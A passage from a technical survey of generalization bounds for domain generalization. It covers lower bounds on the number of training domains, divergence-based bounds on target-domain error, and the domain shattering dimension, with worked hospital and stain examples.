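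Wang, Wu and Zhang, in *Lost Domain Generalization Is a Natural Consequence of Lack of Training Domains* (2024), reach a similar limit from concept shift. In their hard problem there are K possible inputs, and each hospital has its own correct label for each input. The learner has to find the label that most hospitals use. Even if it knows everything about each source hospital, its expected excess risk in the worst case is at least

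$$c\,\min\Big(\frac{K-1}{mh},\sqrt{\frac{K-1}{m}}\Big),$$

where c is now an unspecified constant and h is a lower limit on the margin by which one label leads the other. Each hospital contributes one vote per input, however many patients it has. If 55% of hospitals use one label for some input, it takes about 270 hospitals to identify the majority label with 95% confidence.

Their experiment varied the number of training domains on Colored MNIST. For each training domain they drew the agreement between colour and label at random between 0 and 1, and in the test domain colour was unrelated to the label. They ran nine methods with default settings and five random seeds. The figures below are for models chosen on source data. MLDG simulates new domains by holding out some source domains during training.

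| Training domains | ERM | IRM | CORAL | MLDG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 67.0% | 55.0% | 65.9% | 67.4% |
| 10 | 72.3% | 66.9% | 72.3% | 72.7% |
| 30 | 73.3% | 71.1% | 73.3% | 73.9% |
| 192 | 74.4% | 72.9% | 74.4% | 74.6% |

With 192 domains, ERM comes within one percentage point of the 75% that a classifier would score by reading every digit correctly. It needs no penalty to do this, because colour is correlated with the label in opposite directions in different domains, and these correlations cancel when the data are pooled. With two random training domains, colour predicts the label better than shape in the pooled data, directly or in reverse, in one draw out of four. With four domains, this falls to one draw in twelve. The result depends on how the domains were chosen. If colour agreed with the label in most domains of the population, training on more domains would make ERM rely on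 colour, which would lower its average risk.

*Generalization Bounds for Out-of-distribution Generalization*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), also proves a lower bound on the error in new domains. It finds that under some conditions, ERM's error rate is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. The learner doesn't have to know or estimate how far the target lies from the sources. Like Gouk and colleagues, the paper offers ERM's near-optimality as an explanation for its strong results in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. It also derives a no-free-lunch theorem, so this near-optimality depends on the conditions.

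*How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization* (2025) measures how many domains a class needs with a combinatorial count instead of Rademacher complexity, and proves upper and lower bounds that nearly match.

### When all domains are alike

A developer with three hospitals needs a guarantee that doesn't rely on m being large. Gouk and colleagues obtain one by assuming that any two domains in the population are close. If no model's expected loss can differ by more than η between two domains, then η replaces the domain term:

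$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sup_w\big(L(w)-\hat L(w)\big)\Big]\le2\,\mathrm{Rad}_{\text{ex}}+\eta.$$

This can hold when every hospital treats a mixture of the same patient groups. With two groups whose shares vary between 40% and 60%, η is at most 0.2 for any class of models. It can also hold because of how the models are built. If hospitals differ only in where the tissue lies in the image, and no model in the class responds to position, η is zero. Training a flexible network and then observing that it ignores position on the source hospitals isn't enough, because every model in the class must ignore position.

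Gouk and colleagues tested this with handwritten digits placed on a larger background. Each of the 1,369 positions was a domain with its own rotation, applied to each digit with a fixed probability. They kept the total number of training images constant. A convolutional network that averages over positions needed very few training domains when rotations were rare and more as they became common. A fully connected network, which lacks this built-in averaging, needed many more domains than the convolutional network at every rotation probability. Designing a network to ignore certain differences between domains can therefore replace a large number of training domains, but only for those differences.

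A second assumption is that every domain can produce the same inputs, with probabilities that differ between domains by a factor of at most ρ, and that the labelling rule is the same everywhere. The excess risk of ERM is then at most

$$2\rho\,\mathrm{Rad}_{\text{ex}}+(\rho-1)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\hat L(\hat w)\big],$$

where $\hat w$ is the model that ERM selects. No term depends on m alone. If ERM reaches zero training error and the example term is small, one hospital with enough patients is sufficient, since any input that occurs elsewhere also occurs there.

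Real images can violate this assumption badly. When a classifier can tell two equally common hospitals apart 99.9% of the time, as in the X-ray study, ρ is at least 999. A complexity of 0.001, for example, then adds 2.0 to the bound, which makes the bound vacuous.

### Adding geometry to the space of domains

In *Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) argue that such theorems treat a domain too much like an ordinary example and ignore how near domains are to each other. They represent each domain as a point in Wasserstein space, where the distance between points is the Wasserstein distance, or transport distance.

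The new paper quotes the single-draw bound of Gouk and colleagues, including the faulty confidence term with mn, as evidence that existing theory fails to separate the two levels of sampling. The corrected bound does separate them, because its confidence term depends only on the number of hospitals. The new paper's contribution is a way to make that term smaller when domains are close together.

The paper uses two quantities. The first, invariance, is higher when every domain is closer to the average domain $\bar D$ in the model's representation. It is defined as $1/\sqrt{C-1}$, where C is the largest value, over all possible target domains, of the mean squared density ratio $\mathbb{E}_{\bar D}[(dD/d\bar D)^2]$. If half of all hospitals have 40% tumour patches and half have 60%, and the representation shows only whether a patch contains tumour, C is 1.04 and the invariance is 5. If the representation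 identifies which of 100 equally common hospitals a patch came from, C is 100 and the invariance is about 0.1.

The second quantity, K, is a lower bound on the Ricci curvature of the representation space. A flat space has zero curvature, and a sphere has positive curvature that increases as the sphere gets smaller. When K is positive, a theorem of Lott and Villani bounds the transport distance between a domain and the average domain by at most $\sqrt{2D_{KL}(D\|\bar D)/K}$. So on a space with large positive curvature, distributions that are close in KL divergence are also close in transport distance.

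The proof uses these facts to limit how much the worst gap can change when one source hospital replaces another. The divergence of any domain from the average is at most C − 1, so the change is at most

$$\frac{2}{m}\sqrt{\frac{2(C-1)}{K}}.$$

McDiarmid's inequality turns this into a confidence term proportional to $\sqrt{(C-1)\log(2/\delta)/(mK)}$. The full bound also contains the domain complexity, the average complexity within each hospital, and a second confidence term that falls as $1/\sqrt n$. These last two terms don't shrink as hospitals are added, whereas Gouk and colleagues' example term falls as the total number of patients grows.

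The theorem requires covariate shift, positive curvature, a finite C and a loss with certain properties, most importantly that the expected losses on two domains never differ by more than the transport distance between them. C also depends on the target domains, so a developer can't calculate it from the sources.

For a loss between 0 and 1, replacing one hospital changes the gap by at most 1/m. The curvature therefore helps only if K is greater than 8(C − 1). If the average domain is spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 in five dimensions, then K = 3, so the curvature helps only if C is below 1.375. If a representation reveals which of four equally common styles an image has, then C = 4, and K would have to be above 24.

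Rescaling the representation can also raise K without improving generalisation. Halving all distances multiplies K by four, but a classifier with doubled weights then makes exactly the same predictions as before. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the loss now changes twice as fast with distance and may violate the condition on transport distance. Higher curvature is therefore an advantage only if the loss doesn't become steeper to compensate.

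Wang, Bai and colleagues trained networks whose representations lay on several spheres of equal radius, and varied that radius. They held out each domain in turn from three image collections, using three random seeds. In most cases, a smaller radius gave a smaller difference between target error and training error. The exception was the photograph domain in PACS, where the difference was small at every radius. Wang, Bai and colleagues suggest that this domain may already resemble one of the training domains.

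This is weak evidence for the role of curvature. Training accuracy also varied with the radius, since small spheres leave less room to separate the classes, and a poorer fit can shrink the gap on its own. The paper describes the results as supporting evidence rather than a decisive test. Combining several spheres also doesn't preserve the curvature of each one, so the theorem's condition on the whole representation space may not hold. A second experiment found that the gap usually shrank as the number of source domains rose from one to three, and to six with artificial mixtures of styles. Any bound with a $1/\sqrt m$ term would predict that, whether or not it involves curvature.

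## Bounds that measure how far the target lies from the training domains

A bound on the loss at one particular hospital, rather than on the average loss over a meta-distribution, adds a distance between the training domains and the target to the loss on the training domains. Using the bound requires measuring that distance or assuming a limit on it.

### One source and one target

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the best-known bound of this type. One of their examples is a spam filter that learns from the email of current users and then has to work for a new one. The bound covers classifiers with two possible labels, and its distance depends on how often two models in the class disagree:

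$$\Delta(P,Q)=\sup_{h,h'}\big|P(h\ne h')-Q(h\ne h')\big|.$$

The paper uses twice this quantity and calls it the HΔH-divergence. If $L_s$ and $L_t$ are the error rates at the source and the target, every model h in the class satisfies

$$L_t(h)\le L_s(h)+\Delta(D_s,D_t)+\lambda^*,\qquad\lambda^*=\min_{h'}\big[L_s(h')+L_t(h')\big].$$

The last term is the joint error, the lowest total of the two error rates that any single model in the class can achieve.

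The proof follows the same steps as Dong and colleagues' proof of Theorem 12, but uses Δ in place of $I(R;D)$, which is a distance averaged over domains. If h* is the model that achieves the joint error, h and h* disagree at most Δ more often at the target than at the source. The triangle inequality then adds the error rates of h* at the two domains, which sum to λ*.

Unlike total variation distance, Δ excludes differences that no model in the class can detect. If no model's output depends on the metal token in the X-rays, the token adds nothing to Δ. The developer can also estimate Δ from unlabelled images when the class has a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. To do this, the developer trains a classifier to tell source images from target images, using only classifiers that flag the images on which two models in the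 class disagree. If the best such classifier has an error rate of e on equal numbers of source and target images, the estimate of Δ is 1 − 2e.

The bound then needs an allowance for error in estimating the divergence. With a VC dimension of 10, 10,000 unlabelled images from each domain and 95% confidence, the published allowance is 0.57. The proof supports an allowance of half that, 0.28, because the estimated divergence and its allowance should both be halved, and the paper halves only the first. Both figures are large for a hypothesis class that is tiny compared with those of neural networks.

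The joint error cannot be estimated from unlabelled images. If the target has the same images as the source but reverses every label, Δ is zero and λ* is 1.

### The nearest mixture of sources

Albuquerque, Monteiro and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Distribution Matching*, extended the two-domain bound to several sources. They compare the target with mixtures of the source domains. A mixture with weights $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_m$ takes each patient from hospital i with probability $\pi_i$. Let γ be the distance from the target to the nearest mixture, and let $\Delta_{\max}$ be the largest distance between any two sources. With the weights of the nearest mixture, and if all domains share one labelling rule, their theorem states that

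$$L_t(h)\le\sum_{i=1}^m\pi_iL_{D_i}(h)+\gamma+\Delta_{\max}.$$

If the labelling rules differ, the theorem adds a term for the mismatch between the target's rule and a weighted average of the sources' rules. The published version also omits the factor of one half in Ben-David and colleagues' bound, which doubles both distances.

The proof first compares the target with each source. If the shared labelling rule f belongs to the class, a model's error rate is how often it disagrees with f, so its error rates in two domains differ by at most Δ. Averaging over the sources with weights $\pi_i$ bounds the target error by the weighted source error plus the weighted average distance from the sources to the target. By the triangle inequality, each distance is at most γ plus the distance from that source to the mixture.

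It remains to show that a source and a mixture are never further apart than $\Delta_{\max}$. For any set A of inputs and any two mixtures with weights π and π′,

$$P_\pi(A)-P_{\pi'}(A)=\sum_{i=1}^m\sum_{k=1}^m\pi_i\pi'_k\big(D_i(A)-D_k(A)\big).$$

The right side is a weighted average of differences between pairs of sources, so it can't exceed the largest of them.

The theorem can fail when f is outside the class, though it does not state that f must belong to it. Suppose the class contains only "always tumour" and "always no tumour". These two models disagree on every image, so every distance Δ is zero. But if 40% of patches contain tumour at every source and 60% do at the target, the "always no tumour" model has an error rate of 0.4 at the sources and 0.6 at the target. Ben-David and colleagues' bound still holds because the joint error is 1.

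### A target inside and outside the mixtures

Suppose patches come in three kinds, and the class contains every rule that assigns one label to each kind. At hospital A, 80% of patches are kind 1 and 20% are kind 2. At hospital B, the shares are 60% and 40%. Neither hospital has any patches of kind 3. The model labels kind 1 correctly and kind 2 incorrectly, so its error rate is 0.2 at A and 0.4 at B. The distance between the two hospitals' distributions is 0.2.

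| Target's shares of kinds 1, 2 and 3 | Nearest mixture | Weighted source error | γ | Theorem's bound | Bound without Δ_max | True error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70%, 30%, 0% | half A, half B | 0.30 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 40%, 60%, 0% | B alone | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 60%, 20%, 20% | A alone | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 or 0.40 |

The first target lies inside the set of mixtures, and the other two lie outside it. Every mixture of A and B is equally near the third target, and A gives the lowest bound. The true error on that target depends on how the model labels kind 3, which the training data do not constrain.

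The bound is still correct without $\Delta_{\max}$. When all domains share a labelling rule, a model's error on a mixture is exactly the weighted average of its errors on the sources, so we can compare the target with the mixture directly and never need the distances between sources. A developer who doesn't know the weights can use the highest source error instead:

$$L_t(h)\le\max_iL_{D_i}(h)+\gamma.$$

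If the target is a mixture of the source domains, γ is zero, so the developer can estimate every remaining term in the bound from them. In the example, the bound limits the error to 0.4.

This matters because Albuquerque and colleagues use $\Delta_{\max}$ to justify matching the sources' representations. Matching might still help by lowering γ, and they report some evidence that it does. Their method, G2DM, trains an encoder against classifiers that are each trained to distinguish one source from the others. On PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the estimated distances between the sources and the style left out of training also fell in most cases.

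The evidence on accuracy depends on how Albuquerque and colleagues chose the models. When they used target images to choose, G2DM averaged 73.6% on PACS and ERM averaged 71.6%. When they instead stopped training at the best source accuracy, G2DM averaged 65.6%, and they give no corresponding figure for ERM. A test on brain recordings from 15 people is more convincing because they chose the models without data from the person being tested. At recognising three emotional states in a person left out of training, G2DM scored 55.8% and ERM scored 52.0%.

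Adding a source can't increase γ, since all the old mixtures remain available, so Albuquerque and colleagues recommend diverse training data. In VLCS, which combines four photograph collections, leaving VOC2007 out of the sources lowered ERM's accuracy on Caltech-101 from 97.9% to 84.7%. Leaving out either of the other two sources raised it slightly, to between 98% and 99%, so a new source can make the trained model worse on a particular target even when it enlarges the set of mixtures.

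*Negatives-Dominant Contrastive Learning for Generalization in Imbalanced Domains* (2026) applies the mixture argument to the joint distribution of inputs and labels, so the distance also reflects differences in labels. Chen and colleagues assume that the target is itself a mixture of the sources, and they replace the distance to the target with a measure of how differently models perform across the sources. They argue that the assumption generally holds because a mixture of enough normal distributions can approximate any smooth distribution. But that result allows any choice of normal distributions, whereas a developer can mix only data from the hospitals that supplied it, which will not include children if none of those hospitals treats them.

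### The joint error in a learned representation

An earlier paper by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, applied the two-domain bound to representations. In this version, the distance is between the encoder's outputs on the two domains, and λ* is the joint error of the best classifier that uses those outputs. Lyu, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Barycentric-alignment and Reconstruction Loss Minimization for Domain Generalization*, point out that λ* therefore depends on both the encoder and the unknown target labels. A developer can't minimise it, and most methods treat it as a constant while training the encoder.

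Treating the joint error λ* as a constant can be badly wrong. Suppose 40% of patches at the source hospital and 60% at the target contain tumour, and the encoder records only whether tumour is visible. Then the distance Δ is 0.2 and λ* is zero. If training then changes the encoder until its outputs have the same distribution at both hospitals, Δ falls to zero, but any classifier that uses these outputs predicts tumour equally often at both. Because the true tumour rates differ by 0.2, the classifier's error rates at the two hospitals must add up to at least 0.2. Matching the distributions has therefore raised λ* from zero to at least 0.2, and the developer can't observe this increase.

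Lyu and colleagues replace λ* with terms that show this cost. They add a decoder ψ, which tries to reconstruct the image from its representation. Let $e_s$ and $e_t$ be the mean distances between images and their reconstructions at the source and the target. For a loss between 0 and M, their bound for one source is

$$L_t(h)\le L_s(h)+M\,\|P_t^R-P_s^R\|_1+QK(e_s+e_t)+c.$$

The second term is the $L^1$ distance between the distributions of the representations, which is twice the total variation distance. Q limits how fast the loss changes with the label, and K limits how fast the target's labelling rule changes with the image. The constant c measures how much the two hospitals' labelling rules differ and depends on neither the encoder nor the classifier.

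The proof compares the model with the target's labelling rule at both hospitals. That rule takes an image as input, but the distance covers only representations, so the proof applies the rule to the reconstruction instead of the original image. At each hospital, this changes the expected loss by at most QK times the reconstruction error. The resulting loss depends only on the representation, so its means at the two hospitals differ by at most M times the $L^1$ distance.

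K can be large. If two images with opposite labels are 10 units apart, K is at least 0.1. With Q = 1, a mean reconstruction error of 2 units at each hospital then adds at least 0.4 to the bound. The reconstruction terms also penalise an encoder for discarding a stamp that is irrelevant to the diagnosis. If the encoder allows perfect reconstruction, the representations are as far apart as the original images.

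When there are several source domains, Lyu and colleagues measure the Wasserstein distance from each domain to the sources' barycentre, the distribution with the smallest average squared distance to them. A developer can estimate the source losses, the sources' distances from the barycentre, and the reconstruction error on source images. Estimating the target's distance from the barycentre and its reconstruction error requires target images, and estimating c requires target labels. Lyu and colleagues describe this need for target data as a fundamental limitation of all such analyses unless they make specific assumptions about the unseen domain.

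Their training method minimises the terms of the bound that a developer can estimate. On four DomainBed datasets, with models chosen using source data, it averaged 70.7% accuracy, compared with 68.9% for ERM. When both methods also used SWAD, which averages weights during training, the lead shrank to 0.8 points. They tested the parts of the method separately on three of the datasets.

| Training method | PACS | VLCS | OfficeHome |
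|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.5% | 77.5% | 66.5% |
| Reconstruction only | 85.3% | 77.9% | 65.7% |
| Barycentre only | 86.0% | 78.4% | 67.7% |
| Both | 86.5% | 78.8% | 68.8% |

Reconstruction alone made little difference or did harm, but it added 0.4 to 1.1 points when combined with matching. This fits the idea that reconstruction limits what matching destroys, though the differences are small.

### KL divergence from a known target

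The information-theoretic version of these bounds combines the distance to the target with the information that the model keeps about its training examples. Wu, Manton and colleagues (2020), in *Information-theoretic analysis for transfer learning*, consider n independent examples $Z_1,\dots,Z_n$ from a source $P_s$ and a given target $P_t$. If the loss is σ-sub-Gaussian when the model is paired with an independent target example, then

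$$\big|\mathbb{E}L_t(W)-\mathbb{E}\hat L(W)\big|\le\frac{\sigma}{n}\sum_{j=1}^n\sqrt{2\big(I(W;Z_j)+D_{KL}(P_s\|P_t)\big)}.$$

The proof again uses the inequality derived from Donsker and Varadhan's result. It compares the model paired with one of its training examples to the same model paired with an independent target example. The logarithm of the density ratio splits in two:

$$\log\frac{P(w,z)}{P(w)P_t(z)}=\log\frac{P(w,z)}{P(w)P_s(z)}+\log\frac{P_s(z)}{P_t(z)}.$$

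The first part averages to the mutual information $I(W;Z_j)$, and the second averages to the KL divergence of the source from the target. More training data can reduce the mutual information but not the divergence.

For the hospitals with tumour rates of 40% and 60%, the divergence is 0.081 nats. With σ = 1/2 and no information about individual examples, the bound is 0.201. The model that always answers "no tumour" has a true difference of 0.2, so the bound is almost exact.

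The bound can also be very loose. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis for Transfer Learning* (Wu, Manton and colleagues, 2022) calculates both the bound and the exact gap for estimating the mean of a normal distribution with squared error. If the variance is 1 and the source and target means are 0.1 apart, then with unlimited source data the bound is 0.14 and the true gap is 0.01. As the means get closer, the bound shrinks in proportion to the distance between them, while the true gap shrinks in proportion to the distance squared.

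The KL divergence of the source from the target is infinite if the source contains anything that never occurs at the target, such as films with a metal token. When the input determines the label, the divergence is also infinite if the two hospitals give different labels to the same input. The 2020 paper says it is infinite whenever the input determines the label, but it is finite in the 40% and 60% example, where the input does determine the label. The paper's alternative is total variation distance, which is always finite but close to 1 when the hospitals' images are easy to tell apart.

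Wang and Mao (2022), in *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, show that for a bounded loss we can use the KL divergence in whichever direction is smaller. This helps if the target is identical to one of three equally weighted source hospitals, and only the other two use tokens. The divergence of the pooled sources from the target is then infinite, but in the other direction it is at most log 3 ≈ 1.10 nats, which limits the difference in error rates to 0.74. The highest source error would be a better guarantee here, since the target matches one of the sources.

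For a fixed model and a loss between 0 and M, their bound also separates inputs from labels:

$$|L_t(w)-L_s(w)|\le\frac{M}{\sqrt2}\sqrt{D_{KL}(P_t^X\|P_s^X)+D_{KL}(P_t^{Y|X}\|P_s^{Y|X})}.$$

Unlabelled target images can help estimate only the first divergence. If the loss is symmetric and satisfies the triangle inequality, Wang and Mao can replace the second with the joint error λ*, but the information-theoretic approach then still needs target labels too.

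The Wasserstein distance depends on how far apart examples are, so it can stay small when the KL divergence is infinite. If the loss changes by at most β for each unit of distance between examples, the difference between target and source risk is at most β times the Wasserstein distance. A new scanner that makes every image slightly brighter therefore has little effect on the bound, unless β is large because the model is very sensitive to brightness.

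### Separate terms for label proportions and features

Hospitals can differ in how common tumours are and in how tumours look, and the two differences need different remedies. Yeom, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions*, give each its own term. Let $p_s(c)$ and $p_t(c)$ be the proportions of label c in the pooled sources and at the target, and let $L_{s,c}$ be the source loss on examples with that label. Their bound is

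$$L_t\le L_s+\sum_c|p_t(c)-p_s(c)|\,L_{s,c}+\beta\sum_cp_t(c)\,\mathrm{Wass}\big(P_t^{R|c},P_s^{R|c}\big),$$

where β limits how fast the loss changes with the features.

The target risk is the average of the per-label losses, weighted by the target's label proportions. For each label, the target loss exceeds the source loss by at most β times the distance between the source and target features. Changing from source to target proportions then adds $\sum_c(p_t(c)-p_s(c))L_{s,c}$, and taking absolute values gives the middle term.

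Suppose a model has an error rate of 20% on tumour patches and 5% on normal ones, and tumours look the same everywhere. If the share of tumour patches rises from 40% to 60%, the overall error rate rises from 11% to 14%. The bound is 16%, which is slightly too high because the absolute values ignore the reduction in errors from having fewer normal patches.

| Term | What a developer needs to calculate it |
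|---|---|
| Source loss, overall and for each label | Labelled source data |
| Differences in label proportions | The target's label frequencies, but no images |
| Distances between features for each label | Labelled target images |
| Sensitivity β | The classifier and the loss |

A hospital may know its tumour rate from its own records, so the developer can compute the middle term before anyone collects images there. Without that rate, the developer can use the highest loss for any label, which is 0.20 in the example. If the features are the same at the source and the target, the target risk can't exceed this value, whatever the label proportions are.

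Yeom and colleagues bound the feature distances by the sum of an alignment loss, a measure of scatter, and the diameter of the feature space. The alignment loss is low when features lie near the average features of the same label in other domains. But the diameter alone is an upper bound, because no two distributions in a space can be further apart than its diameter. The alignment loss and the scatter are never negative, so reducing them can't bring the bound below the diameter. The paper concludes from its bound that ERM is insufficient because it leaves the feature distance uncontrolled, but bounding the distance this way doesn't show that alignment controls it.

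Another theorem in the paper applies to any target and any mixture of the sources. It bounds the target risk by the weighted average of the source risks plus β times the Wasserstein distance from the target to the mixture. Like the corrected version of Albuquerque and colleagues' bound, it has no term for the distance between sources. The Wasserstein distance has to be measured over labels as well as features, because otherwise a hospital that reversed every label could be at distance zero from the mixture.

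During training, Yeom and colleagues hold out each source in turn and treat it as the target, which makes every term measurable for that source. The results carry over to a new hospital only if it differs from the sources about as much as the sources differ from each other. If all the source hospitals use similar stains, each held-out hospital will appear close to the rest, even when the real target uses a stain none of them uses.

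## Guarantees for most domains instead of the average domain

A model with an average error rate of 0.25 could be wrong a quarter of the time at every hospital, or always right at three quarters of hospitals and always wrong at the rest. A bound on average risk can't distinguish these cases. Markov's inequality uses the average to bound the fraction of hospitals with high error, but the bound is weak. At most 0.25/0.3 ≈ 83% of hospitals can have an error rate of 0.3 or more, and some models come close to that limit.

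| Error rates across hospitals | Average | Share of hospitals above 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 everywhere | 0.25 | 0% |
| 0 at 75% of hospitals, 1 at 25% | 0.25 | 25% |
| 0 at 19% of hospitals, 0.31 at 81% | 0.25 | 81% |

To guarantee by this route that at most 5% of hospitals exceed 0.3, a developer would need an average error rate of 0.015.

The alternative is to bound the share of bad hospitals directly. For a threshold τ and a share γ, the goal is

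$$P_{D\sim\nu}\{L_D(W)>\tau\}\le\gamma.$$

In *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization*, Dwork, Hu and Shao ask how many source domains a learner needs for a guarantee that holds for most domains. For the blood samples Blanchard and colleagues studied, such a guarantee would cover nearly every new patient instead of the average one.

If a model chosen in advance has an error rate above τ at more than a share γ of hospitals, the chance that it stays within τ at all of m independently sampled hospitals is below $(1-\gamma)^m$. With γ = 0.05, this falls below 5% at m = 59. So a model that meets the threshold at 59 randomly chosen hospitals meets it at 95% or more of all hospitals, with 95% confidence. If the developer picks the best of K candidates, the union bound multiplies the probability by K, and the same guarantee requires 194 hospitals for 1,000 models and 328 for a million.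 These figures assume that the developer knows each model's error rate at each source hospital, which takes enough labelled examples there.

### The min-max rule

Dwork, Hu and Shao assume that one model in the class does reasonably well on every domain. Let τ* be the lowest error threshold that some model meets on all domains the meta-distribution can produce. The theory is useful if τ* is reasonably small, such as 0.3, even if other models reach an error rate of 0.01 at one hospital by relying on features peculiar to that hospital. On Colored MNIST, a classifier that reads only the digit's shape has an error rate of 0.25 in every domain, so τ* is at most 0.25.

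ERM may not find such a model. Suppose one model has an error rate of 0.3 at every hospital, while another has 0 at half of them and 0.5 at the other half. The second has the lower average, 0.25, so ERM picks it once there are enough hospitals, and its error rate then exceeds 0.3 at half of all new hospitals. This is consistent with Gouk and colleagues' result that ERM is near-optimal, because that result concerns average risk.

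The learner in the paper instead chooses the model whose worst estimated error rate on any source domain is lowest:

$$\hat h=\arg\min_h\max_{1\le i\le m}\hat L_{D_i}(h).$$

With five source hospitals, this min-max rule picks the wrong model in the example only if that model makes no errors at any of the five, which has probability 1/32.

### The domain shattering dimension

For an infinite class of models, the developer needs a substitute for K. The domain shattering dimension, G, measures how freely the class's models can do well on some domains and badly on others. A set of domains is α-shattered at τ if, for every way of dividing it into two groups, some model has an error rate below τ − α on every domain in the first group and above τ on every domain in the second. G is the size of the largest such set.

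Suppose each hospital uses one of two stains, and each model has a switch for each stain. A model's error rate at a hospital is 10% if its switch for that hospital's stain is in the right position and 40% if it isn't. Take τ = 0.3 and α = 0.1, so that doing well means an error rate below 0.2. Hospitals A and B use different stains.

| Switches in the right position | Error rate at A | Error rate at B |
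|---|---|---|
| Both | 10% | 10% |
| Only A's | 10% | 40% |
| Only B's | 40% | 10% |
| Neither | 40% | 40% |

The four models produce all four patterns, so A and B are shattered and G is at least 2. G is exactly 2 because any third hospital shares a stain with A or B, and every model has the same error rate at hospitals that share a stain. With k stains and k switches, G = k, however many hospitals there are.

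G also depends on the threshold. If a wrong switch raised the error rate only to 25%, no model's error rate would exceed the threshold of 0.3 on any domain, and G would be zero. The fat-shattering dimension, an older measure, would still be k because it allows a different threshold for each domain. Dwork, Hu and Shao fix a single threshold for this reason.

The dimension also reflects similarity between domains, and the developer doesn't have to model that similarity. Suppose the domains fall into k groups, and within each group every model's error rate stays within α/2 of its error rate on one central domain. Two domains from the same group then can't be on opposite sides of the margin, so G is at most k. The condition only has to hold for models with an error rate of at most τ on one of the two domains being compared. If a single group covers all domains, data from one domain is enough.

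### How many domains are enough

Theorem 4.1 assumes that every estimated error rate on a source domain is within ε of the true one and that τ* ≤ τ − α − 2ε. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of m independent source domains, the min-max model then satisfies

$$P_{D\sim\nu}\{L_D(\hat h)>\tau\}\le O\!\left(\frac{G\log^2m+\log(1/\delta)}{m}\right).$$

The proof starts with the source domains, where the universally good model's estimated error rate is always below τ − α − ε. The min-max model's highest estimated error rate is no higher than the universally good model's, so its true error rate is below τ − α on every source domain.

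We still need to show that a model with this record is unlikely to exceed τ on more than a share γ of new domains. If we draw a second set of m domains, a model that exceeds τ this often will usually do so on more than γm/2 of them. If we then pool the two sets and split them at random into two halves, the chance that all the domains where the model exceeds τ land in the second half is at most $(1-\gamma/4)^m$.

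The union bound multiplies this chance by the number of patterns of good and bad domains that the class can produce. A lemma by Alon and co-authors bounds that number by $(2m)^{O(G\log m)}$, because error rates between τ − α and τ can count as either good or bad. Requiring the product to be at most δ gives the theorem.

The bound falls almost as fast as $1/m$, while bounds on average risk usually fall as $1/\sqrt m$. The faster rate is possible because the chosen model has no bad source domains. The min-max rule doesn't use τ or α, so a developer can run it once and apply the theorem at any threshold that meets the conditions. A higher threshold with the same τ* gives a smaller G and a smaller share of bad domains. Neither the rule nor the proof requires binary labels, so both extend to regression and multiclass classification.

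The theorem's constant is unspecified, but for ten stains we can count the models directly. The switches have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible settings, so by the earlier calculation for finite lists, 194 sources are enough to guarantee that at most 5% of hospitals are bad. If the ten stains are equally common, 51 hospitals are enough to include every stain with 95% probability, and the min-max rule then sets every switch correctly.

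### A lower bound, and cases that need no data

A large G doesn't always mean that the learner needs many domains. If the developer already knows the right position of every switch, G is still ten, but the developer can set all ten without data from any hospital. Dwork, Hu and Shao generalize this example to domains that each have a separate region of inputs, where the learner knows the best labels for each region.

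The lower bound therefore adds uncertainty about the labels. For each of G shattered domains, Theorem 4.4 adds a counterpart that reverses every label and then mixes in easy cases that all models in the class get right. Mixing in these cases keeps the domain shattering dimension at G. With τ = 0.3 and α = 0.1, easy cases make up 71% of each counterpart, and every predictor has an error rate of at least 0.222 on either the original domain or its counterpart.

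Now let a coin toss decide, for each pair, which of the two versions exists. A learner that hasn't seen the version in use can only guess, and it will be wrong about half the time. To do well on nearly all domains, it therefore has to see at least half of the G domains. The result is that no learner can guarantee a share of bad domains below a constant times

$$\min\!\left\{1,\frac{G+\log(1/\delta)}{m}\right\}.$$

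This lower bound matches the upper bound except for the factor $\log^2m$, but it applies to the enlarged family of domains and to a slightly stricter threshold, just under 0.222 in the example. The proof gives a lower bound of G/(16m) when δ is below 1/4 and γ below 1/8. With G = 10, a learner needs data from at least 13 hospitals to guarantee that at most 5% of all hospitals are bad. Dwork, Hu and Shao leave open whether unlabelled data from the new domain would let a learner succeed with fewer source domains than their lower bound requires.

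### The relation to VC dimension

A class with infinite VC dimension can have G = 0. This happens, for example, if all its models agree on every image that hospitals produce and disagree only on other images. Every model then has the same error rate at any given hospital, so the learner needs no source domains to choose between them.

In the other direction, a class with VC dimension d satisfies

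$$G=O\big(d\log(1/\alpha)\big),$$

and for some classes G really is that large. So if the ordinary theory guarantees that a class is learnable from examples of one distribution, it is also learnable in this sense from a finite number of domains.

The logarithm comes from the margin. Models that report tumour when a single score is above a cut-off form a class with VC dimension 1. Shattering k hospitals requires $2^k$ cut-offs. When these are sorted, each neighbouring pair must differ in where they do well, so the error rate crosses the whole margin at one hospital or more. Each crossing requires more than a share α of that hospital's patches to have scores between the two cut-offs, so there are fewer than k/α crossings across the k hospitals. Therefore $2^k-1<k/\alpha$, which allows at most five hospitals for α = 0.1, nine for α = 0.01 and 13 for α = 0.001. The construction in the paper shatters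 four for α = 0.01 and τ = 0.3.

The proof for general classes is also a counting argument. Shattering k domains requires $2^k$ models, any two of which differ in error rate by more than α on some domain. A sample of about k/α² points from each domain is enough to preserve those differences, so the models must label the combined sample in $2^k$ different ways. A class with VC dimension d can produce that many labellings only if k is at most of order d log(1/α).

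This limit is not very informative for large networks. A network that can fit more than half of all possible labellings of the 302,436 tumour patches has a VC dimension of at least 150,000. Its domain shattering dimension might be far smaller, but Dwork, Hu and Shao note that G, like VC dimension, is generally hard to compute.

### Quantile risk minimisation

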